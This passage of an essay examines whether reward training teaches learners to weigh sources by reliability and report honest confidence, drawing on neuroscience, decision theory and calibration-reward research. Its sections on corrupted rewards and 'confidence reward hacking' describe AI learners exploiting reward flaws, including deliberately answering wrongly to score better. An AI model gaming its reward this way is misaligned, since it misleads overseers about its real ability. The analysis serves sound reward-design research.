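People can also keep separate estimates of how informative good and bad news are. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, participants learned faster from whichever outcome, wins or losses, was volatile and therefore informative. Someone who pays more attention to good news may therefore have correctly learned that good news has been more informative.

### Confidence in rats

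The brain also has to judge how reliable its own conclusions are. Medical Xpress' *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (2008) describes work by Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and colleagues, who trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and indicate which was stronger. The choice was hard when the two were nearly equal. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps predict outcomes, fired more strongly after hard choices than after easy ones.

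This firing might only reflect what the rat had learned about each mixture, such as that a particular smell often leads to no reward. A confidence signal should behave differently when the rat makes a mistake. Suppose the rat compares a noisy reading with a boundary of 50 and is more confident the further the reading is from it. A mixture of 80 is easy, and if noise pushes the reading below 50, it will probably be only just below, at around 48. A mixture of 52 is hard, and a wrong reading of 40 is quite possible. On errors, then, confidence should be lower for easy mixtures than for hard ones, the reverse of the pattern on correct choices. Kepecs and colleagues found that the firing of many neurons closely matched the predictions of confidence models, and that learned associations couldn't readily explain it.

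They then delayed the reward and let the rats stop waiting and start a new trial. The rats were more likely to give up after uncertain choices, so their confidence affected how long they waited. When researchers later inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, waiting times no longer reflected confidence properly, but choices were as accurate as before. The region therefore seems to matter more for using or reporting confidence than for making the decision.

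Masset, Ott and colleagues found that single neurons in this region encode confidence in the same way whether a rat is judging smells or sounds. This makes the signal more useful than one tied to a single sense, because the animal can use it to compare decisions based on different kinds of evidence. Confidence signals also appear in the parietal cortex. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded neurons there in monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. Shortly before the monkey responded, neurons thought to support the build-up of evidence for a choice also carried information about whether the choice was correct.

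These results suggest that confidence is simple and widespread, but they give much weaker support to the idea that it has a separate mechanism. In a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory press release republished by Medical Xpress, Kepecs said that estimating confidence in a choice is "no more complex than calculating the choice itself". In the rat experiment, correct choices earned the reward, so confidence in a choice was almost the same quantity as expectation of a reward. Mainen described the neurons as registering how uncertain the rat was that it would get its reward. In a review, Mainen and Kepecs (2009) conclude that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode the variance of an expected outcome as well as its average. They also conclude that the region can predict outcomes both by reinforcement learning and by evaluating confidence, so it apparently does both of the jobs that premise 2 separates.

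### What dopamine signals

The contrast between reward and reliability seems sharpest in dopamine. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* recounts how, in 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys to a reward-learning algorithm from computer science. At first the neurons fired when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a flash of light came before the juice, they fired when the light flashed instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dipped.

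The algorithm, temporal difference learning, produces all three responses from one equation:

δ = r + V(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r is the reward received, V is the future reward expected at each moment, and δ is the reward prediction error. Let the juice be worth 1. For a trained monkey, the light raises the expectation from 0 to 1, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If it doesn't arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. When the juice is missing, δ should fall further after a cue that predicts juice with 90% probability than after one that predicts it with 10%, and The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* notes that dopamine follows this pattern.

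Friston and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference*, propose that dopamine instead encodes precision. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, scanned people playing a decision game and found midbrain activity that followed a model's estimate of how certain they were of getting what they wanted. However, brain scans measure blood oxygen, not dopamine. The two interpretations also often predict the same thing, because news that improves an animal's prospects tends to make it surer of its plan.

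Even if Friston is right about dopamine, it wouldn't represent the reliability estimate required by premise 2. Active inference includes several kinds of precision. *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* matches Yu and Dayan's expected uncertainty to low precision in the link between the true state of the world and what the animal observes, which describes an unreliable source. The precision usually attributed to dopamine concerns which course of action to take. For example, a person can be quite sure that taking an umbrella is best while having little faith in the forecast.

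*Believing in Dopamine* (Gershman and Uchida, 2019) proposes that reward learning and judging uncertainty are linked, because the brain computes reward prediction errors from uncertain beliefs about its situation. Suppose an animal could be in a rich patch, where it gets 10 drops of juice, or a poor one, where it gets none. If it is 80% sure the patch is rich, it expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 drops, and receiving 10 produces an error of 2. If it is only 50% sure, it expects 5, and the same 10 drops produce an error of 5. The reward signal therefore depends on how well the animal has judged its evidence. Such a brain still needs some process to form the beliefs, but its reward prediction errors would reflect its uncertainty, so a recording of them would not be evidence of reward learning alone.

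Other researchers doubt the standard account altogether, according to The Transmitter. In 2019 a team including Nathaniel Daw and Ilana Witten at Princeton reported that dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze responded to many things, including visual cues and movements. Daw had expected the classic model to fit easily. He and his colleagues have since revised it so that each neuron computes errors from its own narrow set of inputs. Other work has found that foot shocks trigger dopamine release and that novel stimuli trigger the most. Joshua Dudman, Luke Coddington and their colleagues propose that dopamine sets the rate of learning. In the updating rule, dopamine would then be part of the gain rather than the error.

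Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues propose a bigger change. In their model, called ANCCR, an animal that experiences a meaningful event looks back for its likely cause, and dopamine triggers the search. They reported in 2022 that ANCCR predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in 11 experiments. In one, mice repeatedly received an unexpected sugar reward, and their dopamine response rose over time, whereas the classic model predicted a fall. Defenders of the classic model reply that Namboodiri tested only simple versions of it. The Transmitter's piece on ANCCR also describes a virtual reality experiment in which researchers suddenly teleported a mouse closer to or further from a reward. Dopamine briefly jumped or dipped each time, as the V(t + 1) − V(t) part of the classic model's equation predicts, but ANCCR didn't reproduce this in the writer's simulations.

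So much about dopamine is unsettled that we can't treat it as a pure reward signal and contrast it with a separate reliability signal. Sandeep Robert Datta of Harvard thinks it may carry "errors in general", of which reward prediction errors are one kind. The best support for premise 2 therefore comes from studies of volatility, in which reward and information varied independently.

### Where human weighting goes wrong

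People who can weigh information by its reliability may still do it badly. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) tested how people learn from sources that sometimes lie. In the main study, 204 participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They never saw the result directly. Instead, one of three computerised agents reported it. One agent told the truth every time, one 75% of the time and one 50% of the time, and participants knew which was which. Their bonus depended on what the machines really paid.

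Reports from an agent that lies half the time carry no information. If a machine has a 60% chance of having paid out, that chance is still 60% after the agent reports a win, because the agent is equally likely to report a win whether or not there was one. An ideal learner would therefore give its reports no weight. Participants learned most from the truthful agent, but they were also about five percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after the uninformative agent reported a win than after it reported a loss. They found good news harder to ignore than bad. The table shows how strongly each kind of report affected later choices, as estimated by a model fitted to participants' behaviour.

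| Agent tells the truth | Weight on reported wins | Weight on reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.83 | 1.25 |
| 75% of the time | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 50% of the time | 0.61 | −0.03 |

The last two weights on losses did not differ reliably from zero. Participants thus believed the unreliable agents when they reported good news and mostly ignored them otherwise. They also learned more from the truthful agent than the Bayesian models predicted, especially when its report followed one from the worthless agent about the same pair of machines.

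Participants knew that the agent lied half the time, but nobody told them that this made its reports equivalent to coin tosses, and some may not have worked it out. The result therefore doesn't show that people knowingly learned from a useless source. An earlier study by the same team, with 104 participants, found no evidence of learning from a 50% agent. That version involved one pair of machines at a time instead of three, so the mistake may depend on how much people have to keep track of. It is also debatable whether distrust strengthens the preference for good news. In the main study, distrust increased the preference relative to the total amount learned from each agent, but the preference's absolute size did not differ reliably between the three agents, and one of the paper's reviewers considered absolute size the better measure.

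Money can also distort people's confidence, even when they are paid to report it accurately. Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, had people make visual judgements and rewarded them for accurately stating how confident they were. Higher stakes improved some aspects of accuracy. But people reported more confidence when they stood to gain money and less when they stood to lose it, even though whether they faced a gain or a loss had no bearing on whether they were right. A critic who holds up the brain as the model for machines has to accept that reward distorts human confidence too, though more mildly.

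### Whether precision can explain anything

One reviewer of the disinformation study objected to calling these errors departures from Bayesian reasoning. An agent with suitable starting beliefs and goals can behave oddly and still be updating correctly, so richer Bayesian models, including active inference, might reproduce the errors. The objection is fair, but it invites the common complaint that explanations based on precision can be adjusted to fit any result.

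The updating rule supports the complaint. Suppose someone expects 10, sees 15 and ends up believing 13, which is a gain of 0.6. A prior variance of 6 and a signal variance of 4 would produce that gain, and so would 1.5 and 1, or any other pair in the same ratio. Every belief between 10 and 15 corresponds to some gain between 0 and 1. A researcher who infers the variances from the person's answer has not explained that answer, because any answer in that range would have fit the theory. Namboodiri makes much the same complaint about reward prediction errors, saying that with the right inputs the model "could literally fit everything".

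To test whether brains weigh information by its reliability, researchers can measure reliability separately and then use it to predict the weights. In 2002, Ernst and Banks did this with people judging an object's height by sight and touch. They measured how variable the judgements were with each sense alone, then predicted how much people would rely on each sense when using both. The predictions were close, including when they made the visual image noisier. Behrens and colleagues' learning model passed a similar test, in which its learning rates came from the sequence of outcomes rather than from the participants' choices.

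The disinformation study shows that a more flexible Bayesian model can fit behavior it would otherwise fail to predict, but not all of it. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues gave the Bayesian model the announced truthfulness of each agent, it wrongly predicted no learning from the worthless one, and their alternative model fitted 71% of participants better. When they made the truthfulness of the two lying agents free parameters, the Bayesian model treated the worthless agent as slightly informative, and the alternative fitted only 54% of participants better, which could easily be chance. Even then, the Bayesian model predicted that people would learn more from reported losses than from reported wins, but they did the opposite. An active inference model might do better, provided its starting beliefs are measured independently of the choices it is meant to explain.

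## Whether maximising reward can teach a learner which sources to trust

According to premise 3, training for reward doesn't produce a mechanism that encodes uncertainty and sets how far new information changes beliefs. Whether it could is partly a mathematical question, because in simple problems we can work out what a learner must know about its sources to earn the most reward. In the examples below, the learner earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

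### How precisely a learner must know its sources

A question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right with probability 0.6. A source names the right answer with probability r, whichever answer that is. A learner that ignores the source and always answers A earns 0.6 per question on average, and one that always repeats the source's answer earns r. To choose between these policies, the learner needs to know only whether r is above 0.6. If r is really 0.9, a learner that believes it is 0.61 earns exactly as much as one that knows the true value. Mistakes near the threshold also cost little, since ignoring a source with an r of 0.62 loses only 0.02 per question. (If r is below 0.4, the learner does best to give the opposite of the source's answer, which earns 1 − r.)

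When sources disagree, the learner needs finer estimates of their reliability. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely at first, and three sources make errors independently. One has reliability 0.8 and names A, while the other two name B. A report from a source with reliability r multiplies the odds of the answer it names by r/(1 − r), so the logarithms of these ratios add. The source naming A contributes ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If the other two are each right 65% of the time, together they contribute 2 × ln(0.65/0.35) = 1.24, and the learner should answer A. If they are each right 70% of the time, they contribute 2 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 1.69, and it should answer B.

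Two agreeing sources outweigh the single one if each is right more than two thirds of the time. For three agreeing sources the threshold is about 61%, and for four it is about 59%. A learner that meets all these disagreements has to narrow down the sources' reliability further than one that meets only the first. In the earlier example, if the probability of A varied between 0.5 and 1 from question to question, the threshold for r would vary with it, and almost any error in the learner's estimate of r would lose it reward on some questions.

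Reward can therefore teach a learner to estimate a source's reliability only as precisely as its decisions require. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a learned model of an environment needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. For example, an assistant whose search results nearly always agree could earn almost the full reward for correct dates without learning which *Prison Break* page to trust when the results disagree.

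### Belief states

Usually nobody tells the learner how reliable a source is (r). Decision theorists call such a problem partly observed, because the learner can't see something that affects its reward. The learner can still keep a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible hidden situation given everything it has observed.

Suppose the source in the first example is either good, with a reliability of 0.9, or poor, with a reliability of 0.5, and the learner starts out thinking these equally likely. After each question the reward reveals which answer was right, and so whether the source was. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs:

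| Source's record so far | Probability that it is good | Expected reliability | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | Follow |
| One right | 0.64 | 0.76 | Follow |
| One wrong | 0.17 | 0.57 | Ignore |
| One right, one wrong | 0.26 | 0.61 | Follow |

The learner stops following the source after a single error, and one later success is just enough to make it start again.

In general, a policy that depends only on the belief state can earn as much expected reward as any other. If two histories lead to the same belief state, any given plan has the same probability of producing each possible future after either history, so a plan that is best after one is also best after the other. The learner need not store the probabilities. Here, it can store counts of the source's right and wrong reports, which contain the same information.

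The best policy also takes into account what each action will reveal. It will give up some immediate reward to try an unproven source if what it learns is likely to make up for the loss later. Prakash and Friston's case for replacing reinforcement learning rests partly on curiosity, but an ideal reward-maximiser already seeks out information whenever its value exceeds the reward given up to get it. How close real training gets to that ideal is an open question.

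### The value of free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers expected reward. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson anticipated the argument in a 1931 paper.

The proof compares deciding now with deciding after seeing the evidence. A learner that decides now picks the one action with the highest expected reward, while a learner that waits can pick a different action for each possible piece of evidence. Waiting can't lower expected reward, because the learner could still take the same action whatever the evidence was. In the first example, consulting a source with an r of 0.8 raises expected reward from 0.6 to 0.8. Consulting one with an r of 0.55 leaves it at 0.6, because the learner answers A whatever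 the source reports.

This guarantee depends on the learner's own probabilities. If it believes that the source with an r of 0.55 has one of 0.8, it expects to gain 0.2 by following the source but actually loses 0.05. Free information is therefore safe for a learner that knows how reliable its sources are, and reward training gives it an incentive to learn this.

Good also assumed that the learner maximises expected utility, that it updates by conditionalization (adopting its old probabilities conditional on the new evidence), and that looking at the evidence doesn't affect which actions succeed. The last assumption fails if, say, a buyer's question prompts a dealer to raise the price. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to uncertain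 evidence, such as a blurry photograph. But *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents. This matters for new sources, because a learner may have no good reason to set the probability that a source is reliable at 0.7 rather than 0.5.

### Networks trained only by reward

Researchers have used meta-learning to test whether real training comes close to this ideal. They train one network on many related tasks, so that it learns how to learn within each new one. These networks are recurrent, meaning their activity carries over from one step to the next and can serve as memory.

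Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained such a network by ordinary reinforcement learning on a version of Behrens and colleagues' volatility task, in which the odds were sometimes stable and sometimes kept switching. After 40,000 training episodes, they froze its connection weights, so any further learning had to happen in its activity. They then estimated its learning rate from its choices, ten trials at a time. Like the human participants, the network learned faster when the odds kept switching. Its learning rate was also thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 used to adjust the weights during training, so the network had acquired a learning procedure different from the one that trained it.

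The activity of about 37% of the network's units tracked how volatile the odds were. Nobody had given the network a volatility signal or rewarded it for estimating volatility. This is close to the mechanism that, according to premise 3, reward training won't produce, though the researchers didn't alter those units to check whether they set the learning rate. As with people, faster learning in a changing world doesn't show that the network would discount a noisy source.

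The training environment also favoured learning to adjust the learning rate. Wang and colleagues linked the odds to the volatility because adjusting the learning rate made less difference to reward under the statistical model in the human study. They report qualitatively similar results with that model but don't show the data. Their choice fits the simple examples, because training for reward does little to teach an adjustment that barely affects reward.

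*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compared trained networks with agents that provably make the best use of their evidence. Only four of its 14 tasks bear on premise 3. In those, the networks learned from reward to choose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. In the other ten, they learned to predict observations and lost more points the less probability they had given to what happened, which trains probabilities directly. On all 14, the trained networks performed almost exactly as well as the ideal agents.

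The slot-machine results apply directly to choosing a source. A machine that pays 1 on 70% of plays and a source whose advice is right 70% of the time pose the same problem to a learner that earns 1 for each right answer. These networks learned to find the better option by trial and error, with reward as their only feedback. That refutes the claim that reward training can never produce a learner that can judge reliability, at least if choosing the more reliable of two sources counts as judging reliability. But the networks didn't have to combine conflicting reports, read text or work out who had copied from whom.

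The evidence about what happens inside these networks is weaker. For a slot machine that either pays or doesn't, the ideal agent needs to remember only the numbers of wins and losses. Mikulik and colleagues could translate between the ideal agent's memory and a trained network's, but not equally well in both directions, likely because the networks kept unnecessary detail, such as the order of wins and losses. On the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks often had memories that matched the ideal agent's about as well as those of trained networks, probably because a large random network stores almost all of its past inputs. The match in memory therefore can't show that reward taught the networks to keep track of the odds, though the match in performance is better evidence of this.

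### What capable agents must encode

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode an approximate model of how its environment behaves. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent was trained, so it also applies to any agent with this ability that was trained for reward.

They recover the model by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. In a rough version for judging a source, the agent bets on whether the source will be right at most k times in its next ten reports or more than k times, for different values of k. If the source is right 80% of the time, the chance of more than seven right reports is 0.68, and the chance of more than eight is 0.38. A good agent will therefore bet on "more than k" when k is 7 or less and on "at most k" when k is 8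 or more. An observer who knew nothing about the source could infer from this switch that its reliability is about 0.8.

The theorem also limits how far the recovered probability can be from the true one. If P is the true probability of an event, n the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, then

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

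If P is 0.8, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent can handle longer goals or fails less often. In an experiment with randomly generated environments of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

By contrast, an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action can be optimal without encoding these probabilities. It only has to identify the best action, much as the learner in the first example only has to determine whether r is above 0.6. This gives critics of reward training a reasonable argument, because an assistant rewarded one answer at a time may have little need for a detailed model of its sources.

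Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment and that the probabilities never change, which excludes a source that gets worse over time. They show that an agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly observed environments and to agents that act partly at random. Such agents must still learn about their environment, though the model that can be recovered from a partly random agent is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to succeed at fewer kinds of goals than the original theorem required. Neither result guarantees that training will produce a capable agent.

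### When the reward itself is wrong

Reward teaches a learner to trust sources that agree with whatever determines the reward. If a rater checks every answer against the second *Prison Break* page, a perfect reward-maximiser will learn to trust that page and answer "May 30".

Random errors in the reward do less harm than systematic ones, which can change how the learner ranks its sources. Suppose that 20% of the time, at random, the learner is rewarded for a wrong answer or denied the reward for a right one. Following a source that is right with probability r then brings an average reward of 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r), or 0.2 + 0.6r. More reliable sources still bring more reward, so the learner can rank its sources correctly, although the smaller differences take longer to detect.

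*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a learner could detect such errors. It distinguishes the true reward, which the designers intend, from the observed reward, which the learner receives. One example is a boat-racing program that scored highly by going round in circles and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

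Their first theorem is that no learner can reliably do well without some assumption about how the observed reward can go wrong. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which a true reward of x becomes 1 − x and the errors change to match, so the learner observes exactly the same rewards and can't tell the two worlds apart. Whatever it does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so if it earns 0.9 in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. Its worst-case regret, meaning how far it falls short of an agent that knows which world it is in, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

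A learner that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, instead of maximising it, can still settle permanently on a false reward if it has no way to find out which rewards are false. Everitt and colleagues show that this can happen even when the learner knows that only a few situations give false rewards and that good situations are common. They construct worlds with N possibly corrupt situations in which both this learner and one that maximises observed reward miss almost all the true reward they could have earned. The learners' average regret approaches 1 − 1/N per step, or 0.99 when N is 100.

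Extra sources of information can solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward for a situation only by being in it, so it has no other evidence that could expose a falsely high reward. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can also learn about a situation from elsewhere. For example, a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is a good idea. If at most q vantage points give false information, the agent can learn the true rewards as long as it can check each situation from a vantage point known to be safe or from more than 2q vantage points. If one vantage point is bad, three are enough because the two good ones agree and form a majority.

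This is also a problem of judging sources, and the agent can solve it only because someone has given it a safe source or a limit on the number of bad ones. Copying between sources makes that limit less reliable, since one false claim repeated at ten vantage points makes all ten bad. Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories about human values and occasional careful evaluations by people could plausibly meet the conditions, but that ordinary reward learning can meet them only if the reward is never corrupt. The text a language model learns from before reward training might supply some of the missing cross-checks, which would help it under premise 4 rather than premise 3.

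When cross-checks aren't available, the agent can limit its risk by choosing at random among all the situations whose observed reward is above some threshold, a method called quantilisation. Everitt and colleagues tested it on a small grid with four good squares, each truly worth 0.9, and one corrupt square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. A standard reward learner stayed on the corrupt square, so it observed an average reward of 0.92 but received a true reward of only 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 observed about the same reward, but its true reward averaged 0.77. With only one good square, its true reward fell to 0.05. Quantilisation doesn't identify which reward is false, so it works well only where good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

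### Finite training and unfamiliar sources

Even with a perfect reward, small differences take a long time to learn. A learner needs about 2,400 checked reports to estimate the reliability of a source with an r of 0.62 to within a standard error of one percentage point, and using that source gains only 0.02 per question over ignoring it. Mikulik and colleagues' results also depend on the network being capable of the best policy and on training reaching it. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, networks had to work out which of two unfamiliar pictures earned a reward. The successful networks learned this for new pictures after a single trial, but only 14 of the 50 reached top performance.

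Rare failures are harder still. If a source lies once in a thousand reports, P in Richens and colleagues' formula is 0.001. Even an otherwise perfect agent with an n of 101 could then be off by about 0.0045, more than four times P, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it behaves as if the source never lies. The agent may lose little reward on average in training but a great deal later, if the one lie concerns something important.

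A learner trained on one population of sources can also misjudge a source from outside it. The learner in the table assumes that every source is right either 90% or 50% of the time. If it is given a source that is right only 20% of the time, it will become nearly certain that the source is poor, but it cannot estimate the source's reliability at below 50%. It will therefore ignore the source and earn 0.6, although it could earn 0.8 by answering the opposite of what the source says.

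Such a learner is also no more cautious when a source is unfamiliar. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents meta-trained to be Bayes-optimal treat a new situation as if they already knew how uncertain it was. For example, an agent whose training sources averaged 70% reliability would assign the same 70% to a kind of website it had never seen. The paper proposes changes to the training procedure and reports that, in simple decision experiments, the resulting agents behaved differently when they recognised that they lacked knowledge.

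## Which rewards make honest confidence pay

The learners in the previous examples only had to answer. Suppose a model must also state its confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being right. Any single answer is either right or wrong, so p is best read as the share of right answers among all the questions that look the same to the model. The model is honest if it states c = p.

### Right-or-wrong grading

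If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average whether it states 30% or 95% confidence, so this reward encourages neither honesty nor exaggeration. Answering "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing earns more on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

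Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, April 2026) that this kind of grading is why language models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. An earlier version circulated as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and part of the mathematics extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

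Kalai and colleagues start with next-word prediction. A model that generates only valid statements could also sort valid statements from invalid ones, so generating is at least as hard as sorting. They prove that the rate of false output is at least about twice the rate of sorting errors. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't tell whether a claim about one is true unless it has seen the fact. In a simplified setting, the rate of false output on such facts is at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contains no errors.

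Later training could correct this by teaching the model to abstain. But developers choose data, methods and finished models largely by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks score an abstention as zero, the same as an error. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. They also prove that when abstentions and errors both score zero, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer, because an abstention never earns credit and at least one answer might.

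The proof about grading is simple and hard to dispute. The argument that benchmarks shape models' behaviour is less direct, because a benchmark score isn't a training reward and the paper doesn't trace any developer's decisions. The case is stronger for RLVR, where a program scores each answer 1 or 0 and that score is used directly to train the model.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose an old remedy from school exams, which is to charge for errors. An abstention earns 0, a right answer earns 1, and a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected reward for answering is then

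p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected reward for answering is positive only when p exceeds t. With t = 0.75, an error subtracts 3 from the reward, so a guess with p = 0.3 earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average. The table gives the expected reward at the four thresholds from the paper's experiments.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
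| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6 | −3 | 0 |

Giving t points for an abstention and zero for an error creates the same incentives, because it only shifts and rescales the scores. Kalai and colleagues add to the old idea by stating the scoring rule in the question, so that one model can guess freely when errors aren't penalized and abstain when they are heavily penalized. They call this an open rubric.

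They acknowledge that real users seldom state a threshold. The scheme also doesn't allow for an answer such as "probably April 4". A single fixed threshold teaches the model only whether p, its chance of being right, is above or below that threshold. With t = 0.75, a model should answer whether its chance of being right is 76% or 99%, and the reward doesn't require it to distinguish the two.

### Proper scoring rules

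To reward the whole estimate, a developer can score the stated number itself. A scoring rule is proper if stating c = p gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other value of c does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. It charges the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

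p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the second term by stating a different confidence, and the first term is zero only when c = p.

Some sensible-looking penalties are not proper. One example is a penalty equal to the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, rather than the square of that gap. At p = 0.3, honestly reporting 30% gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while claiming 0% gives only 0.3. A model trained on this penalty should learn to round every confidence to 0% or 100%.

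The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, gives a penalty of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A version of it is already widely used in next-word prediction, which penalizes a model by −ln of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Pretraining therefore rewards honest probabilities, although these are probabilities of wordings. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a model's probabilities were wrong in a simple way, rescaling them would lower the penalty, so successful pretraining should remove such errors.

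### Rewarding correctness and honesty together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = correctness − (c − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward simplifies to

p² − (c − p)²

The first term depends only on which answer the model gives, and the second only on how far its stated confidence is from the answer's actual chance of being correct. At p = 0.3, a model that states 30% confidence gets an expected reward of 0.3² = 0.09. If it claims 95%, it gets 0.09 − 0.65², or about −0.33.

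Damani and colleagues' theorem has two parts, which both follow from the formula. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is right. Among honestly rated answers, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right, because p² rises with p. If "April 4" has a 70% chance of being the right *Prison Break* date and "May 30" has 30%, the expected rewards for honest ratings are 0.49 and 0.09, so the model maximizes its expected reward by answering "April 4" with 70% confidence.

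This reward also encourages more accurate judgement of sources. In the earlier right-or-wrong example, a learner lost nothing by mistaking a 90% reliable source for a 61% reliable one. Here it would state 61% and lose an average of 0.29², or about 0.08, per question. Telling sources apart also increases the reward when it wouldn't change any answer. Suppose a model repeats claims from two equally common websites, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%. If it states 70% confidence in every claim, it is perfectly calibrated and earns an average of 0.7² = 0.49. If it states 90% for one site and 50% for the other, it earns an average of (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53.

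The theorem describes the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. It does show that maximising reward need not work against honest confidence.

### When a wrong answer pays

The correctness term in this reward is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports its confidence at p = 0.3 receives an average penalty of 0.21. A model that answers "banana" with 0% confidence receives no penalty, because its answer is certain to be wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence reward hacking" for earning more by answering wrongly, or by abstaining where the grader counts that as wrong, so that a low confidence becomes accurate.

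Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always prevent it. With correctness plus the logarithmic score, honest effort at p = 0.3 earns

0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31

A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 earns about 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that failing on purpose earns a higher expected reward than trying to answer correctly whenever p, the model's chance of being right, is below about 0.648. That range includes many questions the model would probably get right.

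Damani and colleagues derive the condition that separates the two rules. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, and let S(c, 1) and S(c, 0) be the penalties for stating c when the answer is right and when it is wrong. If the model is honest, a small increase in p changes its expected reward at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

If this is ever negative, a less accurate answer sometimes gets a higher reward, so the difference in brackets must never exceed λ. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which is about 2.2 at p = 0.1 and 6.9 at p = 0.001. This has no upper limit, so no finite reward for correctness is large enough in every case.

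A bounded rule can still reward deliberate failure if its penalty has too much weight. Doubling the Brier penalty makes the expected reward for honesty p(2p − 1), which is −0.12 at p = 0.3, so the model gets more reward by failing on purpose whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. The developer can also fix the logarithmic rule by limiting stated confidences to between 1/203 and 202/203 and dividing the penalty by ln 202, so that the difference in brackets never exceeds 1.

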